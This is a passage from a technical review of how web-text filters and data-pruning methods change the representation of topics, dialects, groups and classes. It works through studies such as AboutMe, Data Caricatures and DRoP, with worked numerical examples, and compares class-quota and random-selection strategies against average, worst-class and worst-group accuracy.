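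Topic had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. In a separate test on English-language exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did, so a low score is weak evidence of bad writing. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sources. Gururangan and colleagues did not control for topic when they compared schools, so rural students may have scored lower partly because they wrote about different things.

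Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, went further in separating topic from origin. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, and used it to identify the creator's interests, occupation and location. Then they applied ten filters from published language models to another page of each site. One of these was a set of simple rules from the model Gopher, which check such things as page length, repetition and the presence of common English words:

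| Websites | Retention rate, Gopher rules |
|---|---|
| Law | 81% |
| Women's fashion | 53% |
| Northern Europe | 74% |
| Eastern Asia | 69% |
| Individuals | 74% |
| Organisations | 72% |

The topics differ by 28 points and the regions by only five. Nearly 30% of the East Asian sites were about product quality and equipment, a topic that tends to score badly. In a regression that included topic, region and page length, topic generally had the strongest effect on the quality classifiers.

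Much of the regional difference in quality classifiers' scores comes from the kinds of pages that each region produces. Filters that check whether a page is in English, however, still scored Asian websites lowest of all the regions after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. Although one such filter removed only about 5% of all pages, it was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed Asian pages mix English with another language, but the filter also directly penalizes English writing from Asia when it mistakes names of people or places for another language.

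### Dialect, gender and harmful content

Some filters aim to remove offensive material. The text collection C4 is available with and without a block list that removes every page containing certain words. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to find pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. The block list kept 63% of these pages (280,604 of 447,032), compared with 92% of all pages.

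Native speakers checked a sample of the pages that the classifier picked out in C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 63% is therefore a retention rate for pages that the classifier picked out, and the rate for genuine dialect could be higher or lower. Results from a separate tool that detects grammatical features suggest that the dialect itself also became rarer. All the features it measured declined after filtering, some more than others. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards.

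A block list checks for listed words, not dialect. It may remove these pages because they include song lyrics with those words, and if so, it would keep ordinary conversation in the same dialect. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 other filters, and most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with White Americans, especially among song lyrics and social media posts.

Whether filtering affects mentions of women or men more can depend on the type of filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several ways of removing harmful text. Word lists and trained classifiers always removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Quality filters at first seemed to affect men more, though they did not necessarily remove harmful text.

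In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether filtered text should have been removed. They ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that the filters disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. Human annotators, working on a sample of 500 sentences, would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, which makes it hard to attribute the group differences to harmful content alone. The most direct test would take only the sentences that people judged acceptable and compare how often the filters flagged those about each group.

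## Which class shares are best, and why the choice within a class also matters

Most pruning experiments either keep the class shares of the original data or take equal numbers from every class. *Improving Model Classification by Optimizing the Training Dataset* (2025) describes keeping the original shares as the usual practice and examines whether another split would work better. Another split often works better, but the best one depends on what the model is for and on how the examples within each class are chosen.

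In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2011, first published in 2003) tested which class shares work best on 26 two-class datasets. For each dataset, they fixed the size of the training set, varied the smaller class's share from 2% to 95%, and trained decision trees on randomly drawn examples. The dataset's original shares generally gave low error rates, and equal shares generally gave a high area under the ROC curve, though neither was always best. This area is the probability that the model ranks a random member of the smaller class above a random member of the larger one.

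Changing a class's share has two effects. It gives the model more or fewer examples of the class to learn from, and it makes the model more or less likely to predict that class. Weiss and Provost corrected for the second effect after training. Suppose the classes occur in a ratio of 1:5, but the training set contains equal numbers. A branch of a decision tree should then predict the smaller class only if it contains more than five times as many training examples of that class as of the other. With balanced training sets, this correction cut the error rate by a relative 10.6% and made the result worse on only one dataset. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the threshold used to choose between classes, so results on that measure reflect the first effect.

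### The best shares for two overlapping classes

Vysogorets and colleagues solved a simple case exactly. Each example is a single number. The easy class, A, follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The hard class, B, has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The model is a threshold t that labels everything below it A and everything above it B, so its error rates are

error on A = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

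error on B = Φ(t − 1)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Training sets the threshold to minimize errors on the training set. This threshold is the point between the means where the two classes' bell curves cross after each is scaled by its class's share. With equal shares, the curves cross at −0.17, which gives error rates of 4.8% on A and 12.1% on B.

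Moving the threshold lowers one error and raises the other, so the worst-class error is smallest when the two are equal. This happens when the threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both means:

(t + 1) / 0.5 = (1 − t) / 1, so t = −1/3

Both errors are then 9.1%. At this point A's curve is twice as high as B's because A has half the spread, so the scaled curves cross here only if B has twice A's share. In general, the shares should be proportional to the standard deviations. If the classes start out equal in size, pruning to a density of 0.5 means keeping a third of A and two thirds of B.

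The same formulas give the errors for other shares:

| B's share of the training set | Threshold | Error on A | Error on B | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −0.02 | 2.5% | 15.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/2 | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| 2/3 | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3/4 | −0.44 | 13.1% | 7.5% | 10.3% |

The target shares don't depend on the original ones, but the original data may not contain enough of B to reach them at higher densities. With 900 examples of A and 100 of B, the largest subset with a 1:2 ratio of A to B has 50 of A and all 100 of B, a density of 0.15, so any larger subset has too much of A.

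The result assumes that both classes are normally distributed, the model can use only one threshold, the training set is large, and pruning within each class is random. The means must also be far enough apart (at least 0.65 in this example), or labelling everything B would give the fewest errors at these shares. Vysogorets and colleagues extend the argument to more dimensions for classes that spread equally in every direction. Because estimates of a class's spread are noisy, their pruning method for neural networks, DRoP, uses class error rates instead of applying the formula directly.

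Because the example assumes plentiful data, the whole benefit comes from moving the threshold. Training on all the data and then moving the threshold to −1/3 would give the same errors. Weiss and Provost's correction would instead move it back to −0.17. The example is therefore a guide to which shares to keep when pruning, but it is not evidence that pruning makes a model fairer than other adjustments would.

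### The right shares with the wrong examples

A pruning method can produce nearly ideal class shares without any benefit from them. For ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues score each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre in an embedding, and drop the images closest to a centre. Vysogorets and colleagues analysed a version of this rule that drops every point within a distance M of its class mean.

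In the two-class example, M must be about 0.46 to reach a density of 0.5. More of A lies close to its mean, so the rule keeps 36% of A and 64% of B, almost the ideal third and two thirds. But the threshold stays at −0.17, because the rule keeps every point near the boundary, and those points determine the best threshold. The dropped points of A lie between −1.46 and −0.54, and those of B between 0.54 and 1.46. Any threshold between −0.54 and 0.54 already had all of them on the correct side, so dropping them doesn't change the number of errors it makes.

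The errors are therefore still 4.8% and 12.1%. Drawing the same numbers from each class at random would also remove some of the points near the boundary. The threshold would move to −0.31, and the errors would be 8.3% and 9.5%.

The proof requires M to be small, and in this example heavier pruning soon harms accuracy. At a density of 0.4, so few of A's points remain that a threshold of about −1.6, on the far side of the gap in A, gives the fewest training errors. On new data, this threshold would mislabel 88% of A and 0.5% of B. A neural network trained in the usual way probably wouldn't change so abruptly, but the example shows how a rule that favours a hard class can ruin accuracy on an easy one.

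Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, studied classes that don't overlap in the training data. Their model puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes, which in one dimension means midway between the two closest points of opposite classes. Suppose class A has 10,000 examples and class B has 100, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The point in A closest to B is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from A's mean, while the point in B closest to A is only about 2.3 from B's mean. The boundary therefore shifts about 0.7 standard deviations from the midpoint between the means towards B, which raises the error on B.

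Cutting A to 100 random examples removes this shift on average. Keeping the 100 examples nearest the boundary instead would not move the threshold, because A's closest point would remain. If the classes follow uniform distributions, which have no tails, A's size hardly affects the threshold, so there is almost no shift to remove. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for small groups within balanced classes.

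Equal numbers of examples from each class are best in this model because the two classes have the same spread. This result agrees with the formula of Vysogorets and colleagues. *Restoring balance* (2024) also finds equal numbers best in a mathematical model, but only in the limit of a large margin between the classes and unlimited data.

### Poor coverage and mismatched shares

With limited data, the number of examples in a class affects more than the threshold. Zhao and colleagues, in their study of 3D data, split the error of a pruned set into two parts. For any fixed model, the gap between its average loss on the data we care about and its average loss on the subset is at most

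Σ π × (coverage error of the class) + 2L × (total variation distance between π and ρ)

The sum runs over the classes. π is a class's weight in the evaluation, ρ is its share of the subset, and L is the largest possible loss. The coverage error is the difference between the model's average loss on the whole class and its average loss on the examples kept from that class.

For overall accuracy, π is the class's share of the test data, while for mean class accuracy it is the same for every class. The subset from the first section has 480 examples of A and 20 of B, chosen from a dataset of 900 and 100. Its total variation distance is 0.06 from the original shares but 0.46 from equal ones, so it is a fairly good match for overall accuracy and a very poor match for mean class accuracy.

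Weighting the examples during training can remove the mismatch. Classes A and B would have equal total weight if each of the 20 examples of B counted 24 times as much as each example of A. But weighting can't add variety, so those 20 examples would still have to represent all of B. On one imbalanced subset of ShapeNet55, Zhao and colleagues found that a class-balanced loss raised mean class accuracy from 58.41% to 62.16%, while overall accuracy fell from 79.92% to 77.45%.

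To reduce coverage error, they assume that it falls as c / m^γ, where m is the number of examples kept from the class and c measures how complex the class is. For random selection γ is typically ½. One more example then lowers the total by about γπc / m^(γ+1). The best division makes this benefit equal for every class, since otherwise moving an example from one class to another would help. It follows that

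m ∝ (πc)^(1/(1+γ))

With γ = ½ the exponent is 2/3. If A makes up 90% of the test data and B 10%, the best 100 examples are:

| Goal | A and B equally complex | B twice as complex |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 81 A, 19 B | 73 A, 27 B |
| Mean class accuracy | 50 A, 50 B | 39 A, 61 B |

Even when the goal is overall accuracy, the rule nearly doubles B's share, because the tenth example of a class improves the model more than the ninetieth, which partly offsets B's rarity in the test data. Training should still weight the examples back to 90% and 10%, or the mismatch term will grow.

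Nobody knows c in advance, so the rule is hard to apply precisely. It also minimises an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself, and it assumes that the model learns nothing about one class from examples of another.

### How much groups learn from each other

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, dropped that last assumption. They modelled the error on a group as

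error ≈ a / m^p + b / n^q + d

where m is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group itself, and the second what it can learn from anyone. The last term, d, is error that more data can't remove. The values of a, b and d can differ between groups.

If n is fixed, only the first term depends on how we divide the examples. The division that minimizes average error therefore has the same form as Zhao and colleagues' rule, with a in place of c and p in place of γ. Rolf and colleagues prove that if a is the same for all groups, any group with less than an equal share of the population should get at least its population share of the training set. This is a reason to over-represent small groups even if only average error matters.

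They fitted the model to five datasets, allowing the exponents to differ between groups. On a set of animal and vehicle pictures, nearly all the improvement for each group came from its own examples, with exponents close to ½. For predicting ratings from reviews of history and fantasy books, the total number of reviews mattered more. In a set of skin photographs, pictures of older patients helped the model with younger patients, but the reverse effect was small. The estimates were imprecise, and quite different values could fit the same data.

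Average error changed little across a wide middle range of group shares, while errors on individual groups could change considerably. Pruning can therefore often help a weak group without raising average error much. Average error rose sharply only when a group nearly disappeared, for example when animals made up less than 10% of the animal and vehicle pictures.

Rolf and colleagues then tried to predict good shares from a small sample. They drew 2,500 reviews of each type of book, fitted the model, and chose the shares that minimised the predicted error of the worse group. On average over ten trials, new training sets with these shares had a lower worst-group error than sets with equal or population shares, and their average error was no higher. But the recommended share varied widely between trials, from almost zero to 82% for a new set of 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the sample.

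In the model, extra data also never hurts, but in practice it can. One source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin photographs in the largest version of the training set, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that source out raised the area under the ROC curve on the other sources' photographs from 0.890 to 0.905. Keeping more examples from one group can therefore worsen performance on another, even if the second group loses no examples.

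### Random and scored choice within a class

All these formulas assume random selection within each class or group. Zhao and colleagues allow for other selection rules by adding a bias term to the coverage error. If a rule picks unusual members of a class, keeping more examples reduces this bias only slowly until the subset begins to include ordinary members too.

Vysogorets and colleagues separated the effect of class shares from the effect of which examples are kept within each class. They counted how many examples methods such as GraNd and forgetting kept from each class, then drew the same number from each class at random. Training on the random subsets often gave better worst-class accuracy than training on the methods' own subsets. The methods' class shares were reasonable, but their choice of examples within classes lowered worst-class accuracy.

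They also compared ways of filling the quotas set by one rule, which gives more places to classes with higher error. GraNd and forgetting kept the hardest examples of each class. Each cell shows average accuracy followed by worst-class accuracy, in per cent.

| Density | Choice within class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Random | 89.5 / 85.9 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 51.3 / 20.0 |
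| 0.5 | GraNd | 91.6 / 83.8 | 55.9 / 30.1 | 48.6 / 10.7 |
| 0.5 | Forgetting | 91.4 / 84.6 | 64.8 / 34.0 | 42.8 / 12.7 |
| 0.3 | Random | 86.5 / 82.1 | 57.2 / 34.3 | 45.8 / 16.2 |
| 0.3 | GraNd | 85.9 / 78.0 | 35.5 / 15.0 | 29.9 / 4.7 |
| 0.3 | Forgetting | 85.7 / 78.7 | 58.2 / 32.0 | 22.1 / 1.3 |

Random choice within each class had the best worst-class accuracy in every column at both densities. On CIFAR-100 at a density of 0.3, GraNd with its own class shares had a worst-class accuracy of 12.3%. Switching to the quotas raised this to 15.0%, and then replacing the hardest examples with random ones raised it to 34.3%. The shares matter too, since ordinary random pruning without quotas reached only 24.7%.

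The scores gave higher average accuracy than random choice when plenty of data remained. On CIFAR-10 at a density of 0.5, both scores beat random choice by about two points. At a density of 0.8, the three ways of filling the quotas gave similar results on all three datasets, except that worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 differed by a few points. On Waterbirds at a density of 0.1, Dharmasiri and colleagues got 88.6% worst-group accuracy from a group-balanced random subset and 68.5% from the hardest pictures by EL2N, but the subsets also differed in their group shares.

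Liu and Han measured how far the ImageNet pictures that these rules keep are from the centres of their classes. The table gives the median distance rank of 10,000 pictures from each method's 5% subset, from 0 for the nearest picture in a class to 1 for the farthest. The subsets were class-balanced, or very nearly so for random selection, so differences in class shares can't explain the results.

| Method | Median rank of chosen pictures |
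|---|---|
| Herding | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.54 |
| GraNd | 0.66 |
| EL2N | 0.78 |
| K-centre | 0.78 |

GraNd, EL2N and k-centre all chose too few pictures from near the class centres, much like the rule in the two-class example that drops points near the mean. Distance from the centre isn't the only thing that matters, though. EL2N and k-centre had the same median for this distance, but k-centre's average rank for accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 7.1 out of 11, better than EL2N's 9.7, perhaps because k-centre spreads its choices out.

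Random choice isn't necessarily the best way to fill a quota either. Herding, which stays close to the class average, clearly beat it on small subsets of Tiny ImageNet. The evidence against filling small quotas with the hardest examples therefore doesn't apply to every careful selection method.

### Average, worst-class or proportional

The best shares also depend on whose errors count. Suppose that the two normal classes from the earlier example make up 90% and 10% of the cases that the model will meet. With plentiful data and random selection within each class, the formulas give:

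| Training shares, A and B | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error | Mean class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.6% | 22.9% | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| 50% and 50% | 4.8% | 12.1% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| 33% and 67% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The first row has the lowest overall error, the second the lowest mean class error, and the third the lowest worst-class error. Further analysis of the data cannot settle which of these to prefer.

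The argument for overall accuracy is that maximising it minimises the total number of mistakes. Zhao and colleagues defend it for object recognition, where people mostly ask about common things such as doors and tables, and may forgive a mistake about a strange ancient vase. The argument is weaker when mistakes on the rare class do more harm, as in screening for a serious disease. Mean class accuracy suits a model that should recognise every class, however rare.

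Worst-class accuracy is easiest to defend when classes or groups correspond to different people, because someone the model fails gains nothing from its accuracy on everybody else. But protecting the worst class can more than triple the overall error, from 2.8% to 9.1% in the table. It also makes the composition of the whole training set depend on one class, which may be hard because its pictures are ambiguous or its labels wrong. In Rolf and colleagues' model, such a class has a large d, and giving it more examples would take them from other classes for little benefit.

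Keeping the original class proportions avoids having to decide which classes matter more, and makes the model's predicted probabilities more likely to match real frequencies. Random pruning also preserves the proportions of unlabelled groups on average. But the original proportions depend on how the data was collected, and may not match reality. A web dataset may contain few pictures of a large group because few websites show it. Proportional pruning isn't always best even for overall accuracy, since the coverage rule gives small classes more than their share.

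The goals conflict less in very small subsets, where a few extra examples of a rare class help a lot. If coverage error falls with the square root of the number of examples, going from one example to four halves it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on ShapeNet55 by reserving part of the subset for a minimum number from every class, and choosing the rest from the whole dataset by facility location. Reserving up to 20% raised mean class accuracy substantially, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. Beyond that, the two began to pull apart. With 1,100 examples:

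| Part of the subset reserved | Overall accuracy | Mean class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.71% | 73.25% |
| 40% | 87.41% | 77.90% |
| 60% | 85.89% | 80.30% |

Reserving the whole subset, which makes the classes equal in size, was often worse on both measures than reserving part of it. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in complexity between classes, because equal numbers give simple classes more examples than they need and varied classes too few.

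## Methods that control class and group shares

Someone who knows the class of every training example can decide how many to keep from each class before choosing any of them. Take a long-tailed dataset with 9,000 examples of class A, 900 of B and 100 of C, and a budget of 500:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 450 | 45 | 5 |
| At least 20 per class, the rest in proportion | 436 | 44 | 20 |
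| Equal numbers, as far as possible | 200 | 200 | 100 |

With the minimum count, the number of C examples quadruples, while A loses only 14 of its 450. Equal quotas keep every C example, so pruning can't remove any that are mislabelled.

Guaranteeing every class a minimum number of examples takes up more of the subset as the number of classes grows. Zhao and colleagues reserved a fifth of a 1,100-example ShapeNet55 subset for this purpose, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. Each of the 55 classes was guaranteed four examples, whereas keeping the original proportions would have given the smallest class about one. A minimum of 20 examples per class would have filled the whole subset.

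Class quotas help most when class sizes in the subset would otherwise be very unequal. A random tenth of CIFAR-10 already contains 500 pictures per class, give or take 20, and Liu and Han measured 72.66% accuracy with equal quotas and 72.76% without them. On ShapeNet55, however, equal quotas greatly improved EL2N selection. Quotas don't correct a poor choice of examples within each class, or control the shares of groups that span several classes.

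### Sampling from every level of difficulty

The stratified method of Zheng and colleagues needs only a difficulty score for each example. It works as follows:

1. Discard a chosen fraction of the hardest examples.
2. Divide the remaining range of scores into bands of equal width.
3. Split the budget equally between the bands, starting with the band that has the fewest examples. If a band can't fill its quota, share the unused places among the others.
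4. Choose at random within each band.

Suppose we keep 300 of 1,000 examples, using three bands and discarding the hardest 5%:

| Difficulty | Examples | Kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 5% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Hard | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Medium | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Easy | 800 | 150 | 19% |

Using a tenth of CIFAR-10, the method reached an average accuracy of 85.7%, nearly seven points higher than random pruning. On ImageNet, also using a tenth of the data, it was about five points ahead.

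The method ensures that the subset covers the range of difficulty up to the cutoff, but it doesn't guarantee that any class or group will be represented. In the example, a group's retention rate could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on where its scores lie. The method keeps a large share of rare examples just below the cutoff but drops those just above it. When Zhang and colleagues cut the hardest fifth of a long-tailed dataset, the smallest class lost many examples this way.

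### DRoP: quotas from validation errors

DRoP, the method that Vysogorets and colleagues developed, gives more places to the classes on which the query model makes more errors. It needs class labels for the training data and a separate validation set for measuring each class's recall (the model's accuracy on that class). For class k, let N_k be the number of training examples and r_k the recall. With N examples in total and a target density d, the density for class k is

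d_k = d(1 − r_k) / Z, where Z = Σ (1 − r_k) N_k / N

Dividing by Z makes the quotas add up to the budget. If a class has fewer examples than its quota, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the unused places among the other classes in proportion to their error rates, repeating this until it has allocated the whole budget. It then draws each class's examples at random.

Take three classes of 1,000 examples with recalls of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5, and a budget of 1,500. The error rates are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, so Z is 0.25 and the densities are 0.1, 0.4 and 1:

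| Recall | Kept, budget 1,500 | Ratio of shares | Kept, budget 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 0.8 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 |

With a budget of 2,000, the formula first allocates 133, 533 and 1,333 examples to the three classes. The hardest class has only 1,000, so DRoP takes the remaining 333 from the other two in a ratio of 1 to 4.

On CIFAR-100 with the VGG-19 network, training on the half chosen by DRoP instead of all the data raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3% and lowered average accuracy from 70.0% to 63.7%. Most of that 6.3-point drop comes from halving the data, since training on a random half lowers average accuracy by 5.2 points. Compared with a random half, DRoP's quotas lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points and raised worst-class accuracy by 15.2 points.

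DRoP's gain in worst-class accuracy depends on the density. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy was only 40.3% at a density of 0.8, and at 0.3 it was slightly below its full-data level. On Tiny ImageNet at a density of 0.8, it was no higher than with random pruning. DRoP can't change the shares much when pruning is light, because it can keep at most every example of a hard class, and when pruning is heavy even a large share contains few images.

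Methods other than pruning can also help the worst class. Vysogorets and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-100 with a loss that weights each class by its current validation error, the quantity DRoP uses to set its quotas. This raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 9.5 for DRoP. Switching to a network with six times as many parameters, without any pruning, raised worst-class accuracy by almost ten points and average accuracy by four. The larger network takes more computation but avoids the loss of average accuracy.

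### Noisy quotas for small classes

DRoP's quotas are only as reliable as its error estimates. The CIFAR-100 tests had about 50 validation pictures per class, so a class with a true recall of 0.95 would have two or three errors on average. If it happened to have one error instead of four, it would get a quarter of the quota.

DRoP gives a class with no validation errors a quota of zero, which removes the class from the training set. The chance of this is about 8% for a class with a true recall of 0.95 and 50 validation images, and 33% for a class with a recall of 0.8 and only five. Rare classes are the most likely to have so few validation images, so a method meant to protect weak classes could remove one because the query model happened to classify all five images correctly. A query model trained only briefly makes more errors, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

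A minimum count per class prevents this failure. Another remedy is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to each class's validation results. A class with five correct answers out of five then has an estimated error rate of 1/7, or 14%, instead of zero.

DRoP also gives extra places to a class whose errors come from wrong labels or ambiguous pictures, where they do little good.

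### Quotas for fine-tuning and for 3D data

Zhang and colleagues base their quotas on the average EL2N score of each class, so they don't need separate validation data. Their method is for fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one dataset trains further on another. Each class's density, the fraction of its examples kept, is proportional to its average score. If class A has 900 examples with an average score of 0.2 and class B has 100 with an average of 0.6, an overall density of 0.3 keeps 225 of A and 75 of B. At an overall density of 0.5, the formula sets B's quota at 125, more than the 100 examples it has, and the published pseudocode has no step for redistributing the excess.

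The method sorts the examples in each class from easiest to hardest and keeps a continuous block that ends at the same percentile in every class. If the block ends at the 90th percentile, the method keeps class B from the 15th to the 90th percentile and class A from the 65th to the 90th. Every class then loses its hardest tenth, whereas a single cutoff for the whole dataset removes the most from the hard classes.

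This protects small classes but not small groups inside them. On Waterbirds, dropping the hardest tenth of each class could remove every waterbird on land. The method picks the endpoint by fitting a simple, fast model to the embeddings of each candidate subset and testing it on the whole dataset. Losing a group that makes up 1% of the data barely changes the test result.

On CIFAR-100 and on Food101, a set of food photographs, fine-tuning on 30% of the data was as accurate as fine-tuning on all of it and took 60% less computation time. The theory behind the quotas is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues treat the class with the smaller spread as harder, but their formula gives more examples to the class with the larger spread. The formula supports their rule only if the more varied class is harder, as it was in the two-class example of the previous section.

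For 3D objects, Zhao and colleagues combine a small minimum per class with selection by coverage, and let the user choose how far to favour mean class accuracy over overall accuracy. Their final model also learns from the predictions of a teacher network trained on all the data. Because an ordinary teacher would favour common classes, they freeze its embedding and retrain its last layer with a class-balanced loss. They tested the value of a teacher on one imbalanced subset of ShapeNet55:

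| Training on the same subset | Overall accuracy | Mean class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.92% | 58.41% |
| Labels, class-balanced loss | 77.45% | 62.16% |
| Teacher | 82.04% | 64.02% |
| Teacher, class-balanced loss | 81.94% | 63.57% |

Unlike the class-balanced loss alone, the teacher improved both measures. But the method requires training the teacher on the full dataset first, so it saves computation only when several later training runs reuse the same subset and teacher.

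### Controlling groups

The same quota methods work for groups if every training example has a group label. Vysogorets and colleagues tested DRoP on Waterbirds by setting quotas for the four combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy improved significantly, whether they chose the images within each group at random or by EL2N. With random selection, DRoP performed about as well as four bias-reduction methods that train on all the data.

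That comparison favours DRoP over one of the four, Just Train Twice, because DRoP needs a label for every picture to fill its quotas, while Just Train Twice was designed to work without group labels for the training data. The figures for all four came from another paper, so small differences mean little.

How much average accuracy DRoP lost depended on how the researchers calculated the average. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the training set but 39% of the test set. When the researchers weighted the groups by their training shares, as is usual on Waterbirds, DRoP's average accuracy fell sharply at densities of 0.4 and below. It stayed strong compared with the other pruning methods when every test picture counted equally. DRoP prunes landbirds on land most heavily, so an average that gives them nearly three quarters of the weight makes its drop in accuracy look larger.

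Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, which appears on the website of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, approach the problem through theory. They consider weighted subsets that approximate the loss on the full data, and prove that if a method optimises only this overall approximation, the extra error on group j is at least of the order of

σ_j² ρ_j / m

Here m is the subset size, σ_j² is a variance for group j, and ρ_j is the size of the full dataset divided by the size of the group. If a group makes up 1% of the data, ρ_j is 100, so with a subset of 1,000 the bound is proportional to σ_j²/10. We would expect the same from ten examples, which is the group's proportional share of the subset.

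Bukkapatnam and colleagues also say that existing methods systematically keep too few examples from minority groups. That claim is too broad, since keeping the hardest examples or selecting by k-centre can greatly increase a small group's share. The bound is best read as a warning about methods that try to reproduce the average loss, such as CRAIG and GradMatch.

Their own algorithm limits the approximation error for the whole dataset and for each of k groups at once. To keep the error on every group within δ, it needs a subset whose size grows as

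(k d / δ²) log(kB / δ)

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the model is, and B is a further constant. Halving the permitted error therefore takes at least four times as many examples. The VC dimension of a neural network is very large, so the guarantee has little practical force there. With five groups, a VC dimension of one million and δ = 0.1, the first factor alone is 500 million.

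The experiments, on three collections of tasks in Indigenous American, African and Indian languages, are more encouraging. With 10% of the data, FairCore raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14.2 points over random sampling and up to 6.5 points over GradMatch, the strongest competitor. A random subset with equal group sizes would be a more demanding comparison, because such subsets did well on Waterbirds.

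Bukkapatnam and colleagues report no statistically significant loss of average accuracy over five runs. With five paired runs, the mean difference is significant only if it exceeds about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences, so the test could easily miss a modest loss.

Most datasets have no group labels. Glister can work with group labels for the validation set alone, and FairDeDup uses written descriptions of groups instead of labels, but both depend on how well the model represents the groups. Checking a group's share after pruning takes much less labelling than controlling it. If pruning cuts the share from 5% to 2.5%, labelling 1,000 random examples each from the original data and the subset would usually reveal the change, because the difference is about three times its standard error.

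### The case for random selection or shorter training

All of these methods take time that could be used for training. In Liu and Han's 16 comparisons at fixed time budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, each method used the best combination of subset size and training length that fit the budget, but simple strategies did best every time. Class-balanced random subsets did best at the two smallest budgets on CIFAR-10, and either shorter training on all the data or fresh random subsets did best in the rest. These strategies beat the best selector that fit the budget by 0.2 to 7.1 points.

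Herding still won none of the 16 comparisons when Liu and Han excluded its selection time, so that time wasn't the only reason it did poorly. They also compared strategies on ImageNet with about 17 hours of computing time. Each of the last three rows comes from a single run.

| Strategy | Data kept | Epochs | Hours selecting | Hours training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100% | 44 | 0 | 17.1 | 66.17% |
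| Class-balanced random | 70% | 63 | 0 | 17.4 | 65.83% |
| Herding | 50% | 59 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 64.12% |
| K-centre | 50% | 62 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 63.87% |
| Forgetting | 50% | 64 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 63.24% |
| EL2N | 50% | 40 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 61.30% |

Even where selection clearly helped, using more random data was a faster way to get the same accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a random subset of about 14% of the data would have matched the accuracy of the 10% chosen by herding. In the time herding spent on selection, a model could have been trained on a random subset of 30%.

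The 16 comparisons are not independent, because they share training runs and some of the budgets are almost identical. The compute figures are also estimates. When Liu and Han varied each figure at random by up to 10%, an elaborate selector performed best for at least one budget in 17% of the simulations for CIFAR-10 and 9% for Tiny ImageNet. The overall pattern is strong, but an individual close result could change.

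Selection that requires less computation might narrow the gap. In a small trial on Tiny ImageNet, Liu and Han applied herding to only a random half of the data. Herding kept 92% of its advantage over random pruning at a density of 0.05 and 73% at 0.1.

The study measured overall accuracy, not accuracy by class or group. It didn't test DRoP or the stratified method, and its two budget datasets have equal class sizes. Its results are therefore a strong reason not to use herding or EL2N to save time on a single training run, but they don't show which strategy is best for a weak class or a small group.

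A small random subset can contain too few examples of a small group, as Dharmasiri and colleagues found on Waterbirds. Training on all the data for fewer epochs keeps every rare example, but networks tend to learn rare examples late, so a short run may end before the model learns them.

A fair test of DRoP would give the methods it is compared with the same total training time. On CIFAR-100, the query model trained for 16 epochs and the final model for 160 epochs on half the data, which together take about as long as 96 epochs on all of it. Vysogorets and colleagues compared DRoP with full-length training on all the data and on random subsets, but not with a 96-epoch run on all the data. It would also be worth testing a method that uses DRoP's quotas to draw a fresh random subset in every epoch, which would control the class shares without permanently discarding any examples.

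### What a pruning report should disclose

Even the savings that motivate pruning often go unreported. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, looked at ten papers on coreset methods. Eight gave computational efficiency as a reason for reducing data, but only six reported time savings and only one evaluated energy savings. A report on a pruned dataset should give:

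- the density, the score and the keep rule, how long the query model trained, and whether selection ran on the whole dataset or within each class
- the number of examples in each class and known group before and after pruning, with the ratios of shares, the smallest count and the total variation distance
- average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy, with the number of test examples behind each figure
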